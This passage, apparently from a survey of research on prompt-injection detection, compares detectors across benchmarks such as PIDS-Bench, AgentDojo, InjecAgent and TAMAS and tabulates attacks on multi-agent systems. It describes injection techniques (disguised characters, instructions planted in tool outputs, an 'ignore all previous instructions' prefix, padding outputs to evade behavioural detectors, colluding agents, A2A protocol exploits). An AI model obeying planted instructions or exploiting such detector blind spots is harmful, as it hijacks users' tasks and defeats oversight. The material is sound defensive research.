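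Other parts of the benchmark contain 405 disguised attacks, 2,000 texts from four specialist fields, and 1,998 prompts in altered formats. In the results below, the first three detectors were trained on PIDS-Bench's training set, and the other four are ready-made. DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3 are small language models adapted for classification.

| Detector | F1, ordinary test | FPR, hard negatives | Recall, disguised attacks | F1, specialist fields | FPR, altered formats |
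|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.966 | 41% | 97% | 0.951 | 79% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 47% | 99% | 0.889 | 78% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 38% | 99% | 0.960 | 81% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 22% | 91% | 0.910 | 45% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 80% | 97% | 0.795 | 100% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.539 | 15% | 32% | 0.190 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 18% | 48% | 0.792 | 22% |

The DeBERTa-v3 classifier flagged 1.2% of the ordinary benign prompts, 31% of the hard negatives from public corpora and 48% of those written for the benchmark. A different threshold would not have helped much, because the classifier gave about a third of all the hard negatives a score of 0.9 or more. None of the three trained detectors had a threshold that gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of 10% or less on the public prompts.

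Shire and Kim then added 419 hard negatives, similar to those they had written themselves, to the training data. The DeBERTa-v3 classifier's false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the self-written test prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. A developer who tested only on self-written hard negatives would have concluded that the problem was solved. No one has yet tested whether training on hard negatives from public corpora would close the gap.

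The high recall on disguised attacks calls for similar caution because the training data contained the same kinds of disguise. These replace letters with digits or lookalike characters, or insert invisible characters. The result shows that the trained detectors can handle familiar disguises, but it does not show whether they could handle new ones.

DistilBERT failed in two ways when the subject changed, and its single F1 score of 0.889 does not show either failure. It caught only 43.5% of injections phrased in programming vocabulary. In the legal texts it caught nearly all injections but also flagged about a quarter of the benign texts, although that rate varied widely between training runs.

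Shire and Kim altered the format of prompts by putting them inside JSON (a standard format for structured data), surrounding them with filler text, or giving them an opening that resembled a system prompt. The DeBERTa-v3 classifier flagged 72% of the benign prompts in JSON, 80% of those with filler text and 92% of those with the system-prompt opening. The format accounts for only part of these rates, because the benign prompts were already hard negatives (harmless text that is easily mistaken for an attack).

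### Leaving out a whole dataset

The trained detectors in PIDS-Bench had been trained on other attacks from the same datasets as the ordinary test. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, measured how much such familiarity helps. The study pooled 18 datasets, including deepset, BIPIA, Qualifire and LLMail-Inject, with about 105,000 texts in total, 47% of them malicious.

Fomin's main detectors are probes, which are simple classifiers that work on a language model's activations (the numbers that represent its internal state). Llama-3.1-8B processes a text, and a logistic regression classifies the activations at the end of the text.

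In ordinary cross-validation, the tester shuffles all the texts and divides them into five parts, then trains on four parts and tests on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been tested. Nearly every dataset therefore appears in both the training and test data. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the tester trains on all the datasets except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin merged two very similar datasets for this test, which left 17 rounds.

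The AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. This means the share of pairs in which a benign text outscored an attack rose from about 0.4% to 8.8%. The AUROC fell by 8.0 points for probes on Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B.

Six of the datasets have an official test split, so Fomin could also compare the Llama probe's accuracy dataset by dataset. The two accuracies in each row come from different samples of the same dataset.

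| Dataset | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (mixed attacks and benign prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (benign emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (mixed attacks and benign prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Datasets with only one class make shortcuts especially easy, because recognising the dataset is enough to predict the label. Eleven of the 17 datasets had only one class. They do not explain the whole drop, because accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points across five datasets with a substantial share of both classes.

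Some of the drop in AUROC may come from pooling scores across classifiers. Each round trains a new classifier, and Fomin pooled the scores from all of them, although the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset. Pooling can therefore rank an attack from one round below a benign text from another because their scores are on different scales. It can't explain the whole drop, since the AUROC within a single left-out dataset was as low as 0.655 for BIPIA, although it reached 0.994 for SafeGuard.

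Fomin then used a sparse autoencoder to examine what the classifiers had learned. This tool breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. Using these features, a separate classifier identified the dataset a text came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

Of the 50 features with the most weight in the attack classifier, 14 lost more than half of their weight when a particular dataset was left out of training. Fomin calls these features dataset shortcuts. Eight of them barely distinguished attacks from benign texts and seemed to identify datasets instead. The other six distinguished attacks from benign texts, but only when certain datasets were in the training data. One kept 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out. Stricter or looser cut-offs give between 7 and 28 shortcuts.

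Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop. Removing all 14 features changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 point, because other features compensated. In another experiment, Fomin removed the activation patterns that best identified the datasets. Accuracy on left-out data rose by 21.4 points for LLMail-Inject but fell by 34.4 for InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs. The signs of a dataset therefore seem to overlap with the signs of an attack, so it is hard to remove one without the other. None of the seven remedies that Fomin tried came close to closing the gap.

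The performance of ready-made detectors also varies greatly between collections. ProtectAI v2 caught 86% of the injections in the ordinary PIDS-Bench test, but only 8% of the indirect injections in Fomin's pool. A detector from deepset caught 99.8% of the attacks in that pool, but also flagged 82.4% of the benign texts.

### Texts without a sender, a role or a task

These collections are most informative about messages between agents when the planted text is passed on word for word. If a detector misses an attack on a web page, it will probably miss the same words in a message. A detector that catches the attack on the page may still miss it in a message, because a summary may soften an explicit order. Liu and colleagues made a similar change by hand when they rewrote the attack comments, and PromptArmor then missed almost two thirds of them.

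Results on the hard negatives also suggest where false alarms may occur. Among the public prompts in PIDS-Bench, the DeBERTa-v3 classifier flagged 59% of those structured like instructions, such as prompts that assign a role or order a script to be run, and 25% of the rest. An orchestrator's assignments often have that structure, and agents often exchange JSON. High false positive rates on legitimate assignments therefore seem likely, but PIDS-Bench contains no such messages, so it can't be used to measure those rates.

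Some detectors cannot accept the missing information as input. Llama Guard accepts only alternating turns between a user and an assistant. Neither it nor PromptGuard 2 can represent the tool descriptions in InjecAgent, so Fomin had to exclude both detectors from that test. A tester would have to present another agent's message to them as ordinary text or as a user's prompt, which would lose the distinction between an orchestrator's assignment and a sub-agent's report.

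Suppose a test includes each instruction twice, once as a genuine assignment from the orchestrator and once in a summary of a poisoned page. A detector that uses only the instruction's wording has to give both copies the same score. It will classify exactly one copy in each pair correctly, so its accuracy will be 50% at any threshold and its AUROC will be 0.5. A collection that includes each text only once cannot reveal this limit.

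## Tests on recorded traffic of single agents

A detector inside a working agent mainly reads what tools return, such as lists of transactions, search results and confirmations that a setting has changed. Researchers can collect this text by running an agent benchmark's tasks and recording every tool output. Because each output belongs to a task, they can count how many tasks a detector would interrupt as well as how many texts it flags. The recordings cover one agent at a time, so they contain no messages between agents.

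### Three sources of agent traffic

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a text file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gave 629 test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900. The benchmark places the attack text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. After each run, a program inspects the simulated environment to see whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model for this check because a successful injection could hijack that model too.

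*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each case centres on one tool response. For instance, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and the text of the only review is an instruction to book an appointment. The tester gives this response directly to the agent, so the agent does not have to plan or choose a tool first. In a second version of each case, the attacker's instruction follows a fixed demand to ignore all previous instructions.

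The third benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), contains no attacks. It tests customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes records in a database. A program then checks the final state of the database against the correct changes supplied with each task.

All three benchmarks were designed to measure agents, so they report how often an attack succeeds or a task is completed rather than a detector's recall or false positive rate. To test a detector on this traffic, someone first has to label the individual outputs.

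### Clean and differential replay

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Zhuowen Liu, 2026; not the Liu of WAInjectBench) does this without annotators. AgentDojo and τ-bench both supply the tool calls that solve each task, so a script can execute them without a language model.

In a clean replay, the script makes these calls in an environment with no planted injections and records the outputs, so every output is benign. Liu obtained 339 outputs from AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

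In a differential replay, the script fills every slot for attack text and repeats the calls from the clean run. It labels an output as injected if it differs from the same call's output in the clean run, and as benign if the two are identical. In the bank, a list of transactions with a planted description would differ, while the reply "Password updated" would not. The comparison works because only the planted text changes between the two runs.

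Searching each output for the planted text fails on AgentDojo because the benchmark presents tool outputs in YAML, a text format for structured data. The conversion breaks long lines in new places and changes some characters, so the planted text no longer matches the original string. In a first attempt, Liu labelled every output that carried one of the three attack templates as benign.

Such an error inflates the measured false positive rate of good detectors. The main AgentDojo test set has 432 injected and 585 benign outputs, or 144 and 195 for each of three templates. If the search missed one template entirely and found the other two, 144 injected outputs would be labelled benign, raising the benign total to 729. A perfect detector would flag those 144 and appear to have a false positive rate of 20%.

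τ-bench has no slots for attack text, so Liu added InjecAgent's instructions to product names, which a seller on a marketplace might write. This produced 584 injected outputs. On both benchmarks the labels record attempts, because no agent is present to obey or ignore the text.

### Recall depends on the benchmark

Liu tested fifteen detectors released between 2023 and 2026, and also used two general language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, as judges. The judges received the tool output and the user's request, which most of the detectors cannot use. For comparison, Liu also ran the detectors and judges on BIPIA's emails, tables and code. The table gives recall at a threshold that flags 1% of benign items.

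| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen judge | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama judge | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% |

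PIGuard, a classifier from the team that created NotInject, ranks first on BIPIA but thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. A buyer who relied on BIPIA would choose PIGuard, and Liu cites a 2025 Mozilla.ai comparison that praised it for its BIPIA result.

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of detector pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Ranking the detectors by recall, Liu found a τ of 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. With only fifteen detectors, none of these values differs significantly from zero, but the agent benchmarks could still agree moderately.

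The detectors' rankings by false positive rate were much more consistent than their rankings by recall. Kendall's τ between the false positive rankings on AgentDojo and τ-bench was 0.67, which means that about five in six pairs of detectors were in the same order on both. A team can therefore learn something about a detector's false alarms from another agent's traffic, but much less about its recall.

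PIGuard's recall on AgentDojo also depended heavily on the threshold. At its default threshold, it caught 73.1% of the injections and flagged 20.0% of the benign outputs. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of benign outputs, it caught only 2.1% of the injections. Its AUROC, which covers all thresholds, was 0.83.

The 1% threshold on AgentDojo is based on very little data. The 585 benign outputs are almost certainly 195 outputs counted three times, once per attack template, because an output counts as benign only if the attack left it unchanged. A second test set with five other templates has exactly five times 195 benign outputs, and the four methods that Liu reports in detail have the same false positive rates on both sets. Flagging one distinct output therefore raises the false positive rate by about 0.5%, and flagging two brings it slightly above 1%, so one or two unusual benign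 outputs determine the threshold. The Llama judge's recall of 55.3% has a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%. Small differences in the AgentDojo column mean little, but the gap between 2% and 82% is too large to be due to the small sample.

The benign side of that test also leaves out the clean versions of the injected outputs. PIGuard flagged 100 of the full set of 339 clean outputs, but only 39 of the 195 without a slot for attack text (20%), so it must have flagged 61 of the 144 with a slot (42%). Including those 144 among the negatives would probably have raised PIGuard's 1% threshold and lowered its recall, although the effect depends on how many of them have scores near the top. The τ-bench test avoids this problem by using all the clean outputs.

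Detection also depends on what the attacker wants. All of AgentDojo's injections are requests for an action, such as a payment. BIPIA also includes requests for unrelated, harmless tasks, and apart from PIGuard, no detector or judge caught more than 39% of those. Liu asked the judges only about unrequested actions and tasks and told them to let ordinary requests between people pass, so different instructions might have produced different results.

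### From flagged outputs to stopped tasks

When a detector flags a benign tool output, the agent may be unable to finish the user's task. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants to change a password and pay a bill. The tool confirmed that the password had been updated, and PIGuard gave that message a score of 1.00, the highest possible.

Liu counted a task as stopped if the detector flagged any of its benign outputs. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's benign outputs and would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. The 97 tasks have about 3.5 outputs on average. If every task had exactly 3.5 outputs and false alarms were independent, PIGuard would have stopped roughly 70% of the tasks.

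Part of the gap probably comes from differences in task length, because a long task can be stopped only once, however many false alarms it contains. If half the tasks had one output and half had six, the average would still be 3.5 outputs per task, but independent false alarms at the same rate would stop about 59% of tasks.

False alarms also cluster, which becomes clear when several detectors run on the same tasks.

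| Detector | Benign outputs flagged | Tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% |

Task length is the same in every row, so it cannot explain the differences between them. PromptGuard 1 flagged the most outputs but stopped the fewest tasks, so its false alarms were concentrated in fewer tasks. The figures are uncertain because there are only 97 tasks. PIGuard's 95% interval runs from 51% to 70%, which nearly reaches the value predicted by assuming independence.

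Debenedetti and colleagues had earlier added a ProtectAI classifier to a GPT-4o agent and ended the run whenever the classifier flagged a tool output. It raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks.

Tests on ordinary prose would not have revealed how often detectors flag tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 66.9% of τ-bench's outputs. Some of the false positives come from the format. When Liu removed the YAML field names and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate on the main AgentDojo test fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost the same recall. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text, and labelling τ-bench's outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut its false positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. Neither change solved the problem of detecting injections at a low false positive rate. PIGuard's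 recall at a 1% false positive rate was still only 3.0%, and Sheltron's recall on AgentDojo was higher with the label "other".

Several recent detectors raise few false alarms. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 clean outputs and 0.7% of τ-bench's. Zero out of 339 is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 0.9%. At that rate, most alerts would be false if injections were rare.

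### What the detectors had been trained on

PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could search it for the test material. The training data contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs, with the surrounding emails, tables and code. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. The data included 65 of the 75 text attacks and 6 of the 50 code attacks from the training half, but none from the test half. It also included 31% of BIPIA's clean emails.

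The 95.1% recall in the main results comes from the test half alone. When Liu used both halves, recall was 97.9%, so memorised attacks contributed little to the score. But both halves come from the same source and appear in the same kinds of document. Like a random split, the test therefore measures how PIGuard performs on material much like its training data.

PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. Training on these instructions did not help PIGuard detect them in τ-bench tool outputs. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of the 53 and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine.

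By contrast, Liu found no attacks from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent in five public datasets used to train Horizon-Labs. The datasets do contain other injections planted in documents and tool responses, and Horizon-Labs had the highest recall on both agent benchmarks.

Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that have the same form as their training inputs. The comparison within PIGuard supports the claim that having seen an attack's wording in training is not enough. The evidence that a matching form makes detectors work comes from comparing detectors that also differ in size, design and age, and some of them do not fit the pattern. Sheltron was trained on agent inputs, according to its documentation, yet it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections. PromptGuard 2 has no documented training on agent inputs, but it caught more than half the injections on both agent benchmarks with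 almost no false alarms. A stronger test would train the same classifier twice on the same attacks, once as short prompts and once inside tool outputs.

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, came closer to such a test by changing the training data while keeping the method fixed. They studied Attention Tracker, which measures how much of a model's attention falls on the user's instruction and how much on the data. When they set it up with synthetic examples, its average AUROC was 0.97 on deepset's short prompts but 0.57 on AgentDojo. Their own variant, AttnDA, scored 0.62 on AgentDojo after the same synthetic training and 0.94 after training on AgentDojo itself. Attention Tracker improved only to 0.62 with AgentDojo training, so the benefit of suitable data depends on the method. Their AgentDojo sample had only 51 items, from two of the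 four environments.

Training a detector on traffic similar to the test traffic can also inflate its score. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026), built for the software company StackOne, simulates 24 business services, such as Gmail and Salesforce. Dingeto and Leeney trained a detector on 660 injected and 3,070 benign tool responses from the benchmark's runs. It cut the success rate of attacks by 75 to 77 percentage points and flagged none of the benign responses from real runs. It also worked on four services and on attacks written by two models that they had left out of the training data. These are useful controls, but the same pipeline produced all the traffic. Dingeto and Leeney note that the attacks share surface features, such as fake audit-log labels, which a small classifier can learn.

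Liu searched the training data only for exact copies, so the search would miss paraphrases and new attacks from the same generator. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs had published enough training data to search. The attacks were also fixed, and an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would lower its recall. Liu set the 1% thresholds on the test data, which further favours the detectors.

### Scoring a whole session

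A detector can also wait until the agent has finished and then judge the whole session, giving more weight to what the agent did than to any single output. Abbasi and colleagues tested this kind of detector, scoring each trace once after the run and assuming that every alert would go to a human analyst. Their labels record hijacks, so recall here means the share of compromised sessions that the detector identifies afterwards, too late to prevent the attack.

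Most of their experiments used AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark of 12,536 traces from five fields, including banking and medicine. The table shows what an analyst would receive from 1,000 sessions if 20 of them had been hijacked.

| Detector | What it reads | Hijacks caught | False alerts | Alerts in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Tool counts and general behaviour | 15 | 188 | 203 |
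| Recurrent neural network | Order of tools and general behaviour | 14 | 44 | 58 |
| Word and phrase classifier | Full text of every step | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | User's request and the agent's actions | 17 | 216 | 233 |

General behaviour here means features such as the number of steps and the length of the tool outputs. AlignmentCheck, from Meta, prompts a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. The model is not given the tool outputs, which contain the injected text. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck raised even more alerts on AgentDrift, 324 per 1,000 sessions.

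The word and phrase classifier's apparent success came mostly from learning how AgentDrift was made. Each category of trace came from its own template. For example, the word "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training traces and in under 5% of the attacked ones. Removing digits hardly changed the classifier's score, because many other words also indicated the category.

The behavioural detectors also relied on the length of tool outputs, which an attacker could manipulate. Hijacked sessions in AgentDrift had shorter outputs. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each injected output, the logistic regression's recall fell from 77% to 3% and the recurrent network's from 68% to zero. They did not check whether the longer injections would still have hijacked an agent.

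### Unseen tools and a second benchmark

Companies often add tools to their agents, so Abbasi and colleagues measured how a detector performs on tools that were absent from its training data. They hid a growing share of the tool names during testing and changed nothing else.

When all the tools were known, the recurrent network had an AUROC of 0.936, the logistic regression 0.879, and a simpler regression that ignored tool names 0.830. The two regressions were about equal when about half of the tool calls involved unknown tools. When all the tools were unknown, the ranking reversed, with the simpler regression still at 0.830, the full regression at 0.787 and the recurrent network at 0.674. The recurrent network's false positive rate rose from 4.5% to 74%.

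The recurrent network had a special input for unknown tools, but no training trace contained one, so the network had never learned to handle it. Abbasi and colleagues then trained another version, replacing a random fifth of the tool names with this input. Its false positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, and its AUROC fell only to 0.794 when every tool was unknown. The fix is simple, but a test with only familiar tools would not have shown that it was needed.

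Performance fell further on a different benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues used the detectors trained on AgentDrift to score 2,294 hijacked and 392 benign traces from AgentDojo. The AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, which is no better than chance. The word and phrase classifier's AUROC fell from 0.999 on AgentDrift to 0.520 on AgentDojo, but reached 0.996 when the classifier was trained on other AgentDojo tasks instead.

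AgentDojo was just as easy to solve by its wording. Five fixed attack strings appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked traces and in none of the benign ones, so searching for them gave an AUROC of 0.998. The strings also appeared in 94.7% of the traces where the attack failed, which means the search finds nearly all the attempts but does not show which ones succeeded.

AlignmentCheck was the only detector in the study that worked on both benchmarks. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. Checking whether an action serves the user may therefore be less tied to one dataset than looking for particular words or tools. But Meta had already evaluated AlignmentCheck's instructions on AgentDojo, so the result may be optimistic. GPT-4o produced 81% of the hijacked traces, so there is little evidence about other agents.

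AlignmentCheck was also better at separating hijacks from failed attempts. The Claude version flagged 88% of the hijacked sessions and 6% of the sessions in which an attack had failed. Its false positive rate on benign AgentDojo sessions was 3.8%, which would give a precision of about 32% if one session in 50 were hijacked. With Llama, the precision would be about 10%. On AgentDrift, the Claude version's precision at that base rate was only 5%, so its performance on one benchmark poorly predicted the number of false alerts on the other.

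### Instructions that agree with the task

Most tool outputs in these benchmarks are plain data unless an attacker has added something, but the output of real tools sometimes includes legitimate instructions. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker. The checker returns "use active voice for clarity", an instruction that the user wanted.

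Jia and colleagues therefore sort inputs into three classes by comparing them with a higher-priority instruction, which for a tool output is the user's request. A misaligned instruction tries to replace the requested task. An aligned instruction supports the task, as the grammar advice does. Inputs in the third class contain no relevant instruction. They argue that AgentDojo and InjecAgent contain only the first and third classes, so a detector that flags every instruction can score well on them.

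Jia and colleagues' own benchmark covers eight fields, such as coding and shopping, with ten agents in each. They used GPT-4o to generate the material. For attacks through tools, each agent has about 400 tool outputs: 200 with misaligned instructions, 100 with aligned instructions and 100 with no instructions. They trained their detector, AlignSentinel, on eight agents in each field and tested it on the other two. The detector uses a model's attention to the user's request while the model reads the tool output.

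In every field, AlignSentinel flagged at most 1% of the benign outputs and missed at most 1% of the misaligned instructions. PromptGuard 2 raised no false alarms but missed between 70% and 100% of the attacks. DataSentinel flagged 48% of the benign outputs in the entertainment field and 46% in language. Aligned instructions make up half of the benign outputs, so these rates are consistent with DataSentinel flagging nearly all the aligned instructions and almost none of the plain data, but the published figures combine the two kinds and so cannot confirm this.

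Jia and colleagues built the test on which AlignSentinel scored almost perfectly, and one model wrote both the training and the test material. They also tested the detector on IHEval, an independent benchmark of conflicting instructions, where it made almost no errors on tool outputs. These results don't establish whether it would work on AgentDojo's long, structured outputs. Attention Tracker, which also relies on attention, failed on those outputs, but AttnDA shows that a classifier trained on such outputs can still find a useful signal.

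The distinction matters more for messages between agents than for tool outputs, because an orchestrator's assignments are meant to be instructions. Horizon-Labs flagged no clean outputs in AgentDojo, but those were mostly records and confirmations. Its false positive rate on legitimate assignments could be quite different, and neither clean nor differential replay can supply those assignments, because both methods depend on running the same calls twice without a model. When an agent writes the message, two runs may differ even if nobody has planted anything, so a difference doesn't prove an injection.

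Comparing a message with a higher-priority instruction also requires that instruction to be trustworthy. For the email agent in the office assistant, that instruction would normally be the orchestrator's assignment. If hostile text has led the orchestrator to assign the theft, a later message naming the files to send would agree with the assignment, and a detector that compares the two could let it through.

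## Simulated attacks on multi-agent systems

Replayed tool calls contain no messages between agents, so researchers who want such messages build a small multi-agent system, attack it and check what it does. Most of their benchmarks report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

### The parts of a test case

*Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma, Kulkarni et al., 2025) introduces the term "agent cascading injection" for an attack that starts at an entry agent and spreads along a trust graph, which records whose messages each agent accepts. The chain length is the number of handovers from the entry agent to the furthest agent affected, and the blast radius is the number of agents compromised.

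In their simplified model, a compromised agent has some probability p of compromising an agent that trusts it. If k compromised agents write to the same agent, at least one of them succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.3 and two senders, that is 51%. If the attack must instead compromise two agents in sequence, it succeeds with probability 0.3², or 9%. The model assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which is doubtful when two agents relay the same text.

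A benchmark builder must decide six things to turn this into a test. The following example uses the office assistant from earlier, with a harmless placeholder as the payload.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Topology | An orchestrator directs a research agent and an email agent, and the research agent's summary goes to the email agent |
| Benign task | Compare three suppliers' delivery terms and email the comparison to a colleague |
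| Entry point | A customer review on one supplier's page |
| Attacker's goal | A second email, to an inbox that the tester owns |
| Attack text | A request for an email containing only the word "heron-41" |
| Success check | A program searches the simulated outbox for an email to the test inbox containing "heron-41" |

The builder runs the case with and without the planted review. The run without it shows whether the agents can do the task. Changing one row produces a new case. For example, the builder could put the placeholder in the research agent's standing instructions, or intercept the summary sent to the email agent and replace it with the placeholder.

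*ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,356 test cases, with 28 attacks on six existing multi-agent systems. The attacks use three attack surfaces, which are an agent's inputs, its profile, and the messages between agents. The attacker tries to make the system do something else (hijacking), stop it from doing its task (disruption) or extract secrets (exfiltration). The benign tasks come from established tests of mathematics, programming, science and medicine. An and colleagues kept only complex tasks that divide naturally into parts, because a single uncompromised agent could solve an easy task and hide the effect of a compromised agent.

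A program refined the attack texts in rounds. In each round, it generated variants of a text and ran them on several systems, and a language model scored each variant for harm and for its resemblance to ordinary text at that entry point. The best variant became the starting point for the next round. The resulting attack success rates therefore describe attacks selected to work and give little information about how often an average attack would succeed.

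A string search determines success in 771 cases, and a language model judges the other 585, all of which are disruption cases. In one hijacking case, the attacker wants a group of programming agents to deliver code that contacts a certain web address. The check searches the final response for that address, so a response that quoted it as a warning would count as a successful attack. In one disruption case, the code records a success if the judge's reply contains no verdict. Such errors may be rare, since the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 98% of 50 sample tasks.

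### How far an attack travels

Both checks look only at the system's final response. To study how attacks spread, An and colleagues also calculate a Propagation Vulnerability Index (PVI):

PVI = Σᵢ (Lᵢ / Σⱼ Lⱼ) × ASRᵢ

Here ASRᵢ is the success rate when agent i is the malicious one, and Lᵢ is the shortest distance from that agent to the final response. The index is an average of the success rates that gives more weight to distant agents.

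Suppose a research agent writes to an analyst, the analyst writes to an editor, and the editor writes the final response. If the editor's own step counts as 1, the distances are 3, 2 and 1. Suppose also that attacks succeed 20% of the time from the research agent, 50% from the analyst and 80% from the editor. Then

PVI = (3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.8) / 6 = 0.40

Swapping the ASRs of the research agent and the editor leaves the average at 50% but raises the PVI to 0.60, because more attacks now succeed over the longer route. A system with an ASR of 40% from every agent would also have a PVI of 0.40, so the PVI is informative only alongside the plain average. Neither number measures the blast radius, because if one agent obeys the attacker and a later agent corrects the result, the final response shows no sign of the attack.

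### What the success rates depend on

An attack's success can depend heavily on the agents' roles. In one experiment, An and colleagues kept the topology fixed and changed only the role descriptions, and the same attack went from almost always succeeding to mostly failing. Success also depends on the task. With GPT-4o-mini, hijacking a debate system called LLM Debate succeeded in every programming case but only 17% of mathematics cases.

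A low ASR can also reflect incompetence. Of the six systems, CAMEL had the lowest hijacking rate in all four subjects, including zero on medical questions. But it answered only 7% of the medical questions correctly even without an attack. An and colleagues suggest that it was also failing to carry out the attacker's instructions, rather than resisting them.

Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) ran 300 attacks and 100 harmless tasks in *TAMAS*, a benchmark with a four-agent system for each of five fields (education, law, finance, healthcare and news). The attacks include ten cases per field for each of six attack types. They tested ten language models in several arrangements of the agents. In Magentic-One an orchestrator assigns the work, in Round Robin the agents take turns in a fixed order, and in Swarm each agent chooses which one acts next. The table averages the success rates over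 the ten models.

| Attack | Where the hostile text enters | Magentic-One | Round Robin | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | User's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Impersonation of an authority | User's request | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Indirect injection | Tool output | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| Byzantine agent, which gives false or senseless answers | One agent's standing instructions | 44% | 47% | 47% |
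| Colluding agents | Several agents' standing instructions | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| Contradicting agents | Two agents' standing instructions | 10% | 23% | 14% |

Indirect injection succeeded about half as often under an orchestrator as in the other two arrangements. The low success rates for colluding agents are misleading. Kavathekar and colleagues count refusals separately from failed attempts, and under Magentic-One no model refused any collusion case. The agents tried to carry out the attack and failed in 96% of cases, sometimes because only one of them did its part. An agent that tries and fails has still acted on hostile instructions, so the attack success rate (ASR) undercounts hijacks.

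GPT-4o completed 79% of the harmless tasks under Magentic-One, while DeepSeek-R1-32B completed 17% in Swarm. Kavathekar and colleagues combine this completion rate with a safety score in an Effective Robustness Score, whose published values match the harmonic mean of the two. The small model Llama-3.1-8B, in another arrangement, scored highest, with 80.7 out of 100, largely because it refused more often.

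### Attacks that leave nothing to read

When an attack in TAMAS starts from a compromised agent, the hostile instructions stay in that agent's prompt, and the other agents see only what it writes. A false figure from a Byzantine agent may contain no instruction, in which case a detector that looks for injections in messages would find nothing.

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests six attacks on systems that communicate through the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. It classes two as supply-chain manipulations, which affect which agents a system chooses, and four as exploits of weaknesses in the protocol's logic, which affect how agents handle tasks and files.

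| Attack | Class | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCard spoofing | Supply chain | Publishes a near-copy of a genuine agent's card |
| Capability cloaking | Supply chain | Registers a harmless-looking agent with hidden functions |
| Cycle overflow | Protocol logic | Gets agents to send a task back and forth without end |
| Half-open task flooding | Protocol logic | Opens many tasks and never supplies the input they wait for |
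| Agent-side request forgery | Protocol logic | Sends a file link to an internal address, which the agent opens with its own privileges |
| Artifact-triggered script injection | Protocol logic | Returns a document with a script that can run in the user's browser |

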